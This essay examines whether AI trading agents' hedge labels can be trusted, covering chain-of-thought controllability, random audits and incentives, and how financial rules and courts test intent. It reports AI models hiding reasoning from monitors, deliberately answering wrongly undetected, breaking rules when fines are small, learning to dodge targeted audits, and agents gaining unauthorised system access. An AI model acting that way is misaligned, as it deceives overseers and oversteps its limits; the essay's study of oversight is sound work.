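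A dealer could respond by refusing the discount to any agent that sends a short or empty trace. Agents would then have a reason to send long traces about fuel bills, and the dealer would again be giving discounts based on what agents write.

### Can an agent keep its purpose out of its trace?

There is a good argument against this pessimism, which assumes that an agent can write whatever trace serves it best. On a hard task, a model needs to reason in its trace to get the right answer, and it may have little control over what it writes there. If so, a speculator's agent would reveal the bet while working out how to place it.

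Early in 2026, the evidence favoured this argument. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of 13 models in which no leading model followed more than 15.4% of instructions about the form or content of its trace. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. They also had less control over their traces the longer they reasoned.

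Those figures are out of date. On the same type of test, with traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In AISI's September test, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. In one example, the researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

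A dishonest trading agent can hide its plan if it can leave "sell after a $5 rise" out of its reasoning, but being able to reason in capital letters doesn't help it. Van Deventer and colleagues found that omission is largely separate from the ability to add material or change the style. Across 12 models that did not include Astra, those that were better at omission tended to be slightly worse at the other skills, with an average correlation of −0.29. Skill at omission sometimes went with traces that were harder to monitor, while the other skills mostly went with traces that were easier to monitor. The split is tentative because they had only two omission tasks, but it suggests that an overall score for control can mislead. Astra's scores rose on all eight types of instruction, though, and AISI's December results confirm that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified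 content.

AISI found that models still struggle to keep something out of a trace that runs to tens of thousands of words. Astra has also failed to conceal reasoning that it needs. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that take 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a coding job. A monitor that saw both its trace and its actions detected the mathematics every time, although the monitor knew what to look for. But when Astra deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and tried to hide it, a monitor reading the trace caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Choosing a false label is much more like deliberately giving a wrong answer than like secretly solving a long mathematics problem.

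Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. AISI now estimates that Astra can solve competition problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Its September estimate for Astra was 31 minutes, though it cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. The reason control over the trace has risen so quickly is disputed. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, but the essay argues that this alone can't explain so large a drop. Pachocki and colleagues found that training on model-generated data can increase control, but they regard control as an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

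The essay also argues that monitoring can fail even when an agent has to write out its reasoning. A revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. Likewise, an agent placing a bet can write down contract sizes, delivery dates and cash requirements, which a hedger would also need. Its written reasoning reveals the bet only if it has to include a step that no hedger would take. Dividing 150 surplus contracts among several dealers so that none of them sees the total might be such a step, but the agent could describe it as a way to get better prices.

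AISI's findings on omission come only from tests that explicitly told the models what to leave out, and it has no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. A safety team can take some comfort from that, because nobody there wants the model to hide anything. The dealer is in a weaker position, because the firm that deploys the agent writes its instructions and can tell it never to mention resale.

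## Random audits of typed claims

A dealer can discourage false HEDGE labels by checking some orders and penalising firms whose labels are false. Checking every order in full would be slow and expensive, so Bańka and Chudziak propose checking a few fixed fields on a random share of orders, and they test this with their AI Trader and Risk Manager. With the fields, the Risk Manager approved over 96% of borderline trades, compared with 9% or less without them, and it let through very few trades that broke the limits. Their figures suggest that the threat of an audit was not the main reason the Trader complied, although Bańka and Chudziak credit it.

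### From proposal to decision

The Trader sends a proposed trade with four typed claims and a short explanation. The first claim is the declared intent, HEDGE or SPECULATE. Two more state whether the trade's risk and its net delta are within the company's limits. Delta measures how much a position gains or loses when the price of the underlying asset moves. The last claim gives the Trader's confidence. The decision is based on the claims because a program can compare them with the limits and with one another. The explanation only adds context.

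The system then audits the proposal with probability q, the audit intensity. An audit checks B of the four claims, chosen at random, where B is the audit budget. If every checked claim holds up, the Risk Manager accepts the trade. If any of them fails, the Risk Manager rejects the trade and the Trader incurs a penalty. If there is nothing to check, the audit is inconclusive and the Risk Manager also rejects the trade.

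Without an audit, the Risk Manager accepts a proposal if its typed claims are present and acceptable. It rejects a proposal without claims unless the trade's reported figures are comfortably inside the limits. Bańka and Chudziak call this the safe-margin exception.

Suppose the haulage firm's risk manager lets its trading agent buy futures on at most 5% more fuel than the firm needs. If the firm needs 100,000 barrels, an order for 104 contracts is just within the limit. If the agent sends no claims, the risk manager refuses the order and the firm stays unhedged, even though the order broke no rule. Bańka and Chudziak call this kind of loss the "cost of silence". An order for 60 contracts would probably qualify for the exception.

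### When does honesty pay?

Suppose the Trader gains V if the Risk Manager accepts a trade that breaks the rules, and loses L if an audit exposes the false report. Let p be the probability of exposure, and let C_false and C_true be the costs of writing a false and a truthful report. On average, a false report earns

(1 − p)V − pL − C_false.

A truthful report on the same trade doesn't win approval, so it earns −C_true. Honesty is at least as profitable when

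p(V + L) ≥ V + C_true − C_false.

The inequality printed in the paper has the two costs the wrong way round, which would mean that a lie needs more policing when it is harder to write. The slip makes no difference if the costs are equal, and a false HEDGE takes no longer to write than a true one. The condition is then

p ≥ V / (V + L).

The probability of exposure, p, can't be higher than q, because only an audit can expose the Trader. It is lower than q if the audit skips some claims. When a single claim is false and a check always detects it, p = q × B/4.

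For the dealer's $5,000 discount, auditing every claim on 30% of orders would require a penalty of at least $5,000 × 0.7/0.3, or about $11,700. If each audit checked only one of the four claims, the audits would expose a false HEDGE label on 7.5% of orders, and the penalty would have to be about $61,700.

A dealer can avoid some audits by focusing on reports that are worth faking. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who apply for benefits or credit and may misreport their circumstances. A false report of type k is worth its payment minus the expected penalty, pay(k) − p_k × pen(k), so reports that earn larger payments generally need more audits or larger penalties. In the fuel trade, no firm gains by falsely writing SPECULATE, so the dealer doesn't need to audit those orders as long as audits never make mistakes.

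### Borderline trades with and without claims

GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, played both the Trader and the Risk Manager. In each episode, the simulation generated the Trader's true intent and risk figures, as well as the limits. In about half the episodes, which Bańka and Chudziak call ambiguous, the trade was a real hedge whose risk and delta were under the limits but within 8% of them. Each setting ran for 1,000 episodes, 200 with each of five random seeds (starting values for the random draws).

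In the main comparison, V was 1, L was 2 and each audit checked all four claims. With claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of ambiguous trades at every audit intensity. Without claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. It approved the 9% under the safe-margin exception, which presumably no longer led to approval once an audit found nothing to check.

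Bańka and Chudziak also calculated joint welfare by adding the two agents' payoffs, including penalties, audit costs and a small charge for each word of explanation.

| Audit intensity (q) | Welfare with claims | Welfare without claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
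| 1.0 | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.61 |

The advantage of sending claims grows with audit intensity, but only because the silent Trader does worse. Welfare with claims is highest when there are few audits or none. This is expected because all the trades deserved approval, so an audit could only add costs or reject a good trade by mistake.

The low approval rate without claims also follows largely from the strict acceptance rule. Such a rule makes sense only if some ambiguous trades are bad, and these episodes contained no bad ones. A Risk Manager that approved every ambiguous trade unseen would have been right every time, and a program that gave the same four favourable answers to every question would have done just as well as the claims did. The episodes therefore can't show whether the claims helped the Risk Manager tell good ambiguous trades from bad ones.

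### Did the threat of audits keep the Trader honest?

Bańka and Chudziak tested the audits by fixing q at 0.3 and varying first the payoffs, then the audit budget. They counted an accepted trade as a bad approval if it broke the true limits.

| Setting | Audits that failed | Bad approvals | Ambiguous trades approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (V = 1, L = 2) | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Temptation (V = 2, L = 1) | 20% | 0.4% | 99% |
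| Strict punishment (V = 1, L = 4) | 17% | 0.0% | 96% |
| One claim checked | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| Two claims checked | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| Four claims checked | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Bad approvals were rare throughout. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that audits restrain a strategic Trader even under temptation, and that the prospect of a random check on one claim is enough to keep it honest about all four.

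The paper's own honesty condition doesn't support this. It requires a probability of exposure of at least 1/3 at baseline, 2/3 under temptation and 1/5 under strict punishment. With q at 0.3, that probability can't exceed 0.3. Even at that maximum, a false report earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 at baseline and 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 under temptation. Its average payoff is negative only under strict punishment, at −0.5. A Trader that maximised its average payoff would therefore have lied at baseline and under temptation whenever a lie could win approval for a bad trade.

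At baseline, the gain from lying is so small that a slight dislike of risk could explain the Trader's honesty. That explanation is much less plausible under temptation, where lying would give the Trader a 70% chance of winning 2 and a 30% chance of losing 1.

One-claim audits deter false intent labels even less. They check the intent label in 7.5% of proposals, so a false label would earn 0.775 on average at the baseline payoffs. Auditing every proposal this way would check only 25% of intent labels, still below the third needed to deter false ones.

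*Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) makes a better case for checking only one claim. In its model, a receiver wants to learn several facts from a sender but can verify only one. By choosing that fact at random in a suitable way, the receiver can often learn all of them. Whether this works depends on the sender's payoff. It can work if looking good on one point is worth less to a sender who already looks good on the others, and it fails if it is worth strictly more. The Risk Manager's rule resembles the unfavourable case, because an acceptable risk figure is worth little to the Trader unless the other claims are acceptable too. However, the theorem doesn't settle whether the rule works, because the Trader also faces a fine.

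The results without audits are harder to reconcile with deterrence. When there were no audits (q = 0), the Trader had nothing to lose by lying, yet bad approvals were still below 1%. Bańka and Chudziak write that a tempted Trader (V = 2, L = 1) does exploit the claims without audits. But their incentive sweep used only q = 0.3, and none of their tables covers V = 2 and L = 1 with q = 0.

### What else could have kept bad trades out?

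At baseline, the system would have audited about 300 of the 1,000 proposals, and 20% of those audits failed. Because it chose proposals at random, about 140 of the 700 unaudited ones would have failed an audit too. If the Risk Manager had approved just 14 of those 140, and all 14 had broken the limits, bad approvals would have been about 1.5% instead of 0.2%. This suggests that either the Risk Manager rejected nearly all of the 140 without an audit, or most of the audit failures had nothing to do with the limits.

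The first possibility fits the rules of the experiment. An audit fails if a checked claim violates a constraint, so even a truthful admission that the trade is too risky may fail. The Risk Manager would reject such a trade based on the claim alone. If this is what happened, GPT-4.1 mostly filled in the fields truthfully, and the acceptance rule blocked the trades whose claims violated a constraint. That would explain why the payoffs and audits made so little difference.

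The one-claim audits support this reading, because bad approvals stayed at 0.6% even though the audits never penalised the Trader. The lack of penalties is odd, though. If 26% of proposals contain something that a full audit would catch, checking one random claim should catch at least a quarter of those, or 6.5% of proposals. That would be about 20 failures in some 300 audits, but there were none. Bańka and Chudziak note that a one-claim audit fails only when the sampled check fails, which explains why there were fewer failures, but not why there were zero. Perhaps most problems appeared only when the audit compared two claims.

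Small differences in the table mean little. The baseline run and the run with four claims checked appear to use the same settings, yet bad approvals were 0.2% in one and 1.0% in the other, a wider gap than any between the incentive settings.

The published results also don't show how often the HEDGE label was false, because bad approvals measure broken limits and a speculator can stay within them. Audits in the simulation were perfect because they could look up the Trader's true intent, which no dealer can do. Every Trader that explained itself used typed claims, so there was no comparison with ordinary prose. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge these last two limitations and say that the results may depend on the model and its prompts.

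The experiment does establish a narrower but useful result. A company that refuses unexplained borderline trades will turn away many good ones, and an AI trader can recover nearly all of those by filling in four fields and writing fewer than 20 words. GPT-4.1 did this without letting many bad trades through, at least under these prompts. A company could reasonably adopt typed claims for that reason alone.

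### How other models respond to penalties

Another Trader might not behave as GPT-4.1 did. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost an extra $2,400.

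When the instructions stated the requirement without a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. It obeyed every time again when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time, with or without the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, but the fall from 100% to 34% is too large to be due to chance.

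The assistants were deciding whether to obey a rule, not whether to lie about a trade. They were mostly open about their choices and mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations. Still, the result suggests that if a modest penalty for false labels is announced, a model that had been honest by default might start to weigh the penalty against the discount.

Models may also fail to work out what an audit rule rewards. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five Qwen and DeepSeek models to report how strongly each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor could check a report by changing that part of the question a few times and counting how often the answer changed. The models then chose from a menu of possible reports, including a truthful one and one that denied every influence. When the menu listed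 each report's expected payoff, they almost always picked the report with the highest payoff. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. If GPT-4.1 is similar, that may explain why Bańka and Chudziak saw little effect from changing V and L in its instructions.

### Choosing what to audit and how often

The study by Zhang and colleagues also shows how an audit can penalize an honest agent. Suppose a price forecast changes the fuel agent's order half the time, so the honest report is 0.5. If the auditor runs three trials, the measured share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the honest report cannot match it. With a penalty equal to the squared error, the honest agent loses 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08, on average. An auditor with a limited budget might test mainly the influences that the agent reports as strong. The agent can then avoid the penalty by reporting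 that nothing influenced it.

In their calculations, a program that always chose the report with the highest reward hid 36.9% of the influences under this rule. When the chance of an audit did not depend on the report, all its reports were truthful. When 10% of the audits were spread evenly over all the influences, regardless of the report, about 98% of reports were truthful.

Bańka and Chudziak's audits meet this standard because q is the same for every proposal. Their safe-margin exception is less secure because it depends on figures that the Trader reports. A Trader that understated its risk could use the exception whenever it escaped an audit.

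An agent could learn to do this in training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with rewards from an imperfect scoring model, and used occasional audits by better scorers to penalise them for undeserved reward. In one version, audits took place only when two scoring models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. During training, about 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could still be due to chance, but it is what we would expect from an agent learning to avoid audits. Random audits improved the models about as much per audit as targeted ones did.

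Under the honesty condition, a large fine can make up for rare audits, because a higher L lowers the detection rate required. Wang and colleagues also tested this in training, raising the share of audited responses from 2% to 20% while keeping the expected fine constant. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with rare, heavy fines and 71.4% with frequent, light ones. They attribute part of the effect to rare, heavy fines disrupting training, because a few unlucky responses then dominate each update. A firm that trains its trading agent on audit results would probably do better with frequent checks and modest penalties.

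### An auditor has incentives too

In Bańka and Chudziak's model, q never changes. A real risk manager who pays for audits and rarely finds anything will be tempted to stop, and lying then becomes profitable again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem with an agent that may misbehave and an auditor that chooses when to check. If audits are costly and the penalty is large enough to deter, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing.

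The Trader and the auditor are in equilibrium only when each is indifferent between its options. The Trader is indifferent when the audit rate is V/(V + L), the same threshold as before. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching a dishonest report, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 for a false accusation. If a share h of reports is honest, an audit's average payoff is 10(1 − h) − 2h − 1. The auditor is indifferent when this is zero, which happens when h is 75%.

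Raising the penalty L from 2 to 4 would lower the balancing audit rate from 1/3 to 1/5 but leave honesty at 75%, because the auditor would respond by checking less. To make the Trader more honest, the company would have to change the auditor's rewards, for example by deducting less for each audit. Agarwal and colleagues add that agents in training might not settle at this balance, and suggest adjusting the rewards as training goes on.

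A company can avoid the problem by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits find nothing. Das and colleagues' model assumes such a commitment, and in it higher penalties can only help the auditor. Fixing q is therefore an important part of Bańka and Chudziak's design, but a company could easily lose this protection if a manager could cut the audit budget after a year with few findings.

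### A test that could separate the explanations

To test whether audits deter false labels, an experiment needs cases in which the Trader gains from a false label. Half the trades could be hedges and half bets, with identical orders, and the Risk Manager would refuse any bet that the Trader labelled honestly. The main measure would be the share of bets labelled HEDGE, which reflects deterrence more directly than bad approvals do.

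The researchers would then vary the audit rate on both sides of each threshold. If an audit always exposes a false label, the average gain from lying is V − q(V + L).

| Audit intensity (q) | V = 1, L = 2 | V = 2, L = 1 | V = 1, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.1 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −3.0 |

A Trader that maximises its average payoff will lie exactly when the figure is positive. A habitually honest Trader will tell the truth even at q = 0, and one that always writes HEDGE will still write it at q = 0.8. A risk-averse Trader will stop lying somewhat before the figure turns negative.

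A simple program should play the Trader as well, to confirm that the simulation rewards what its designers think it rewards. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a suitable program, which receives the public rules and the audit probability, calculates the expected payoff of every possible report and submits the one with the highest. Because the program has no instruction to be honest, it will mark a bet SPECULATE only if the incentives favor that report.

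The language models should come from several developers, and each should play with and without a table of expected payoffs. Some should also go through rounds of training that reward approved trades, because a model that ignores the incentives at first may still learn, after thousands of trades, that HEDGE gets trades approved.

The test also needs Traders that explain themselves in ordinary prose, giving the same facts as the typed claims. Otherwise we can't tell whether the fixed format matters or only the extra information. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a study of AI agents that set prices under antitrust rules, provides some evidence in favour of the format. The agents wrote private notes and a public justification, and filled in a structured disclosure flag. The flag was the clearest guide to their strategies, but none of the three was reliable.

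Finally, the audits should make mistakes. Suppose an audit exposes a share s of false HEDGE labels but also wrongly fails a share f of true ones. Lying stops paying when

q × s ≥ V / (V + L).

If s is 80%, the required audit rate at baseline rises from 33% to 42%, and under temptation from 67% to 83%. Honest hedgers now pay for some of the errors. Each one loses q × f × (V + L) on average, because a false alarm costs it both the approval and the penalty. At the lowest audit rate that deters lying, this loss equals

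V × f / s.

With f at 10% and s at 80%, an honest hedger loses an eighth of what approval is worth, or $625 of the dealer's $5,000 discount. A higher penalty doesn't reduce this loss, because it allows fewer audits but makes each false alarm cost more.

The test should therefore include audits limited to records a dealer could see, such as fuel invoices, supply contracts and the firm's total position. These records would expose most false labels from a firm with no fuel to buy, and f/s would be small. But a firm that plans to sell its 100 contracts after a $5 rise has the same records on the day of the trade as a firm that will hold the contracts. An audit that day would fail both equally often, so f would equal s. Deterring the early seller would then cost the honest hedger the whole discount.

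## How financial rules and courts test a claimed intention

Officials who police human traders can't see a plan to sell early either. Three US rules deal with part of this problem in different ways, by setting a deadline for calling a trade a hedge and by naming the facts that can contradict the claim.

| Rule | What the firm states | Deadline | Evidence that can contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
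| Position limits | Size of the position, hedging strategy and dealings in the physical commodity | Usually before the position exceeds the limit | Purchases, sales and stocks that the position is supposed to offset |
| Tax | That the trade is a hedge, and what it hedges | The same day for the label, 35 days for the hedged item | The firm's business risks, hedging policy and records |
| Hedge accounting | The contract, the hedged item, the risk and the method of testing | The start of the hedge | Later changes in the value of both |

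### An exemption for large positions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities. A trader may exceed the limit with a "bona fide hedging" position. *Limits on Positions*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sets out the conditions. The position must substitute for a later transaction in the physical market and be economically appropriate for reducing a business's price risks. It must also arise from possible changes in the value of things the business owns, owes, provides or buys, or expects to.

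None of these conditions refers to the trader's motive. Suppose the limit for the haulage firm's fuel were 80 contracts. The firm could still hold 100, because it expects to buy 100,000 barrels. If it held 250, the CFTC could recognise only 100 of them as a hedge, and the remaining 150 alone would exceed the limit. If the limit were 300, the firm could hold all 250 without giving a reason.

According to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, a trader may exceed the limit without advance approval if the hedge is on a standard list. For other hedges, the trader must apply and describe their dealings in the physical commodity, including the positions that offset their futures. If their hedging needs rise suddenly, they can apply up to five business days after exceeding the limit, but they must explain the rise. They must renew an approved application when the facts change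 materially, and the CFTC can withdraw recognition and order them to reduce the position.

The rules also address splitting a purchase between dealers, such as buying 100 contracts from one and 150 from another. A trader must add together all the positions it controls, and generally those in accounts where it owns 10% or more. CustomsMobile's *Guidance on Gross Hedging Positions and Positions Held During the Spot Period* applies to firms that count their exposures without netting them against one another. It requires them to measure risk consistently and in line with their own past practice, so they can't pick whichever measure suits today's order.

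One provision covers dealers that have to rely on another firm's claim to be hedging. A dealer might sell a swap, a private contract that can do the same job as futures, to a firm that is hedging, and then buy futures to cover its own risk. Those futures can also count as a hedge if the firm states in writing that its swap is one. The dealer may rely on that statement in good faith unless it has information that would make a reasonable person doubt it, and it must keep the records for at least two years after the swap expires. Good-faith reliance protects the dealer's exemption, but it doesn't compensate a dealer who charged too little because the statement was false.

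### A tax label that can only cost money

A US corporation can deduct a capital loss only from capital gains, but it can deduct an ordinary business loss from its other income. It therefore has an incentive to wait for the result of each trade and call the losing ones hedges. The eCFR's *Hedging transactions* prevents this by requiring the firm to identify a hedge in its own books before the end of the day it makes the trade. The firm must also name the hedged item within 35 days and, for a planned purchase, give the expected date and quantity. In a three-month fuel trade, the firm could use some hindsight to choose which purchase the futures covered, but not to decide whether they were a hedge.

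The label has different effects on gains and losses. Suppose a firm with no fuel to buy marks 100 contracts as a hedge. If fuel rises by $10, its $1 million gain is ordinary income, because the label binds the firm even when it is wrong. If fuel falls by $10, the label doesn't turn the $1 million loss into an ordinary one, because the trade was never a hedge. There is an exception for honest mistakes, but a deliberately false label gains the firm nothing unless the tax authority fails to notice it. A firm that omits the label generally can't claim hedge treatment afterwards, and if it had no reasonable grounds for the omission, its gain is ordinary anyway.

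This is why the rule can be so flexible about form. A firm may mark the trade ticket, or even declare in advance that all its later trades in a certain contract are hedges of a certain item. An agent that writes HEDGE on every fuel order could meet the requirement on form, but the firm would still have to show that it made each trade primarily to manage risk. The 100 contracts should pass that test. A single order for 250 should fail because it leaves the firm with more risk than if it held no futures at all, although the firm might argue that 100 of them were a separate hedge.

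The early sale is harder to classify. Under the tax rule, a firm can hedge any part of its risk for any part of the time, and frequent buying and selling doesn't disqualify a hedge. Selling after a $5 rise is therefore compatible with an honest hedge. But a trade made for speculative purposes is not a hedge, so the reason for the original purchase still matters. Under the rule, a firm's minutes and "other records" can serve as evidence of its hedging strategy. An agent's log seems to qualify as such a record, and a log that contained the plan to sell could weaken the firm's claim that it was hedging.

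### Hedge accounting checks the quantities again

Companies normally report changes in the value of their futures as profit or loss straight away. Under the US accounting standard for derivatives, known as Topic 815, a firm that hedges a planned purchase can hold back those gains and losses until the purchase affects its profits. It must document the hedge at the start, the purchase must be probable, and the futures must be highly effective at offsetting the risk. The firm reassesses effectiveness at least every three months. Accountants commonly look for a ratio between 80% and 125%:

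change in value of the futures / change in cost of the hedged purchase.

With a $10 rise, this ratio is $1 million / $1 million, or 100%, for the 100 contracts. For all 250 it is 250%, so the hedge fails. But the firm may designate 40% of the position (100 contracts) as the hedge and report the results of the other 150 immediately. This lets the accounts show a mixed position accurately, which a choice between HEDGE and SPECULATE cannot do.

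If the firm sells its 100 contracts after a $5 rise, it gets $500,000 in cash but generally can't report the gain until the fuel purchase affects its profits. That removes one motive for selling early, though a firm that wants the cash will sell anyway. If the firm repeatedly fails to make its planned purchases, auditors will also question whether it can use hedge accounting again.

### The London Whale

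In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio it had described as a hedge. The portfolio belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. It contained credit derivatives, contracts whose value changes with the creditworthiness of borrowers. The positions were so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded them in London, the "London Whale".

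The bank's explanation was plausible, because a bank loses money on its loans when borrowers get into trouble, and the portfolio was supposed to gain in those conditions. But the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in a March 2013 report that the bank had not documented which assets the portfolio hedged, tested the size and effectiveness of the hedge, or shown how the portfolio reduced the bank's risk.

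In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The obvious way was to sell positions, but according to the Senate report, the traders bought more derivatives that would gain if credit improved, intending them to offset the existing ones. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The portfolio also changed direction, so that on balance it would now lose money when credit worsened, as the bank's loans would. The haulage firm would be in the same situation if it had sold fuel futures instead of buying them.

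The bank's risk controls detected the change. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. In January it adopted a new model for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day, and the new model cut the office's estimate by about half. Traders then valued their positions too favourably, which hid about $660 million of losses in the first quarter. On 13 April the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed press reports about the trades as "a complete tempest in a teapot".

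A HEDGE label on this portfolio might have been defensible in 2008 but was wrong by March 2012, so a check at the start would have missed the failure. Typed claims about risk, like those in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, are especially vulnerable to a change of model like this one. If the trading side can choose the model that calculates the risk, it can truthfully claim to be within the limit and still exceed the limit the risk manager had in mind.

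The Senate report recommended that regulators require banks to document a hedge when they create it, including the assets it covers, how it lowers risk and how the bank will test it. Regulators could then check a claimed hedge without knowing what the trader was thinking, because a bank that couldn't name the assets couldn't show that it had a hedge.

### How a court found intent in a program

Criminal courts sometimes have to establish what a trader intended. Spoofing, a crime in the US since 2010, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. Such an order looks like any other, and cancelling orders is normal. A jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing and fraud in 2015. On appeal, he pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The appeal court upheld the conviction, and Judge Ripple's 2017 opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia*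 explains how the evidence could still prove intent.

Coscia had commissioned two trading programs. To sell a few copper futures, for example, they placed a small sell order slightly above the market price and then much larger buy orders at rising prices. The large orders gave the impression of strong demand, so the price rose and another trader took the small order. The programs then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy the futures back more cheaply. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The programs earned Coscia $1.4 million over about ten weeks in 2011.

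Much of the evidence came from the design of the programs. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, when one of them began to fill, or once the small order had filled. A trader who wants to buy 50 contracts has little reason to cancel the order when someone starts to sell them. The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". Coscia said that the large orders were real and that other traders could, and sometimes did, trade against them.

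The order pattern made that hard to believe. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as the average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64. Ripple noted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing. The appeal court only had to decide whether a rational jury could have convicted on all the evidence together, an easier test than the one the jury faced.

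The opinion distinguishes an order that a trader always means to cancel from one that depends on a later event, such as a stop-loss order, which sells when the price reaches a set level. The fuel agent's plan to sell after a $5 rise also depends on a later event. The plan is legal in itself and becomes deceptive only if the firm has told a lender that it will hold the contracts. The methods used against Coscia could help prove that the plan existed.

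Applying them to an AI agent would be harder. A trained model contains no line of code such as "sell after a $5 rise". The nearest equivalents are the firm's instructions to the agent and the testimony of whoever wrote them. An instruction to mark every order HEDGE would be about as damaging as Park's testimony, but an agent that learned to do this in training might have no such instruction. The haulage firm also trades too rarely to leave a clear pattern. Coscia's programs repeated their cycle tens of thousands of times, while a firm that buys futures once a quarter makes only eight purchases in two years. The exchanges could also compare Coscia with every other trader in the market, but a dealer sees only its own customers.

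### Does the law need the agent's reasons?

When a program's design no longer reveals its purpose, its written reasoning becomes more important. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that cannot be monitored undermines accountability, and that advances in AI's capability must not make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with the incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

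Server records can prove such a break-in without a reasoning trace. It is harder to tell from them whether the agent misunderstood its task or knew it was breaking a rule, and this may affect how much blame belongs to the user, the firm or the developer. O'Keefe and Winter's concern is therefore strongest where liability depends on knowledge or purpose. It matters less for the hedging rules, because an inspector can compare 250 contracts with 100,000 barrels even if the agent's reasoning is unreadable.

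An agent's reasons might seem to matter even less in contract disputes. Courts enforce what a person's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person on the other side. In the classic American case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court held a man to a sale he said he had agreed to as a joke. In *The Phantom Agent*, Dan Gervais and John Nay argue that contract law never depended on what was in anyone's head. On this view, a firm whose agent promises to hold its futures has made that promise, whatever the agent was computing at the time.

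The law professor Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (2026), replies that this is only sometimes right. Even in *Lucy*, it mattered whether the person enforcing the deal had believed it was serious. A dealer that knew the HEDGE label was automatic might struggle to claim it had relied on the label. What a party honestly believed can also matter in disputes about good faith, deliberate breach and mistake. When a contract is ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood by it when they signed.

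The word HEDGE is dangerously ambiguous, because a lender may take it to mean that the whole fuel bill is safe when the firm has covered only part of it. Hoffman compares such cases to *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name. Two people in a long business relationship usually have past dealings that help a court choose between the meanings, but two agents that have just met may have none.

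Hoffman doubts that the agents' logs would settle the matter, and distinguishes two kinds of log. A provenance record contains the agent's instructions, authority, tool calls and commitments, with times and signatures. Software companies are well on the way to providing this. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted, and Hoffman isn't sure that one exists for most current models. If someone asks an agent months later why it agreed to a deal, it composes a new answer, which may differ from the one it gives the next day.

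That is a good reason to ignore the later answer, but Hoffman extends the criticism to the reasoning trace and concludes that it has no obvious value as evidence. This goes too far, because a saved trace doesn't change when someone questions the agent again, and it was written before the outcome was known. In the two-action announcement games, agents' private plans usually predicted their actions much better than their public announcements did. A court could reasonably give some weight to a plan written in those conditions, but it should give much less to one written by an agent that expected the other side to read it.

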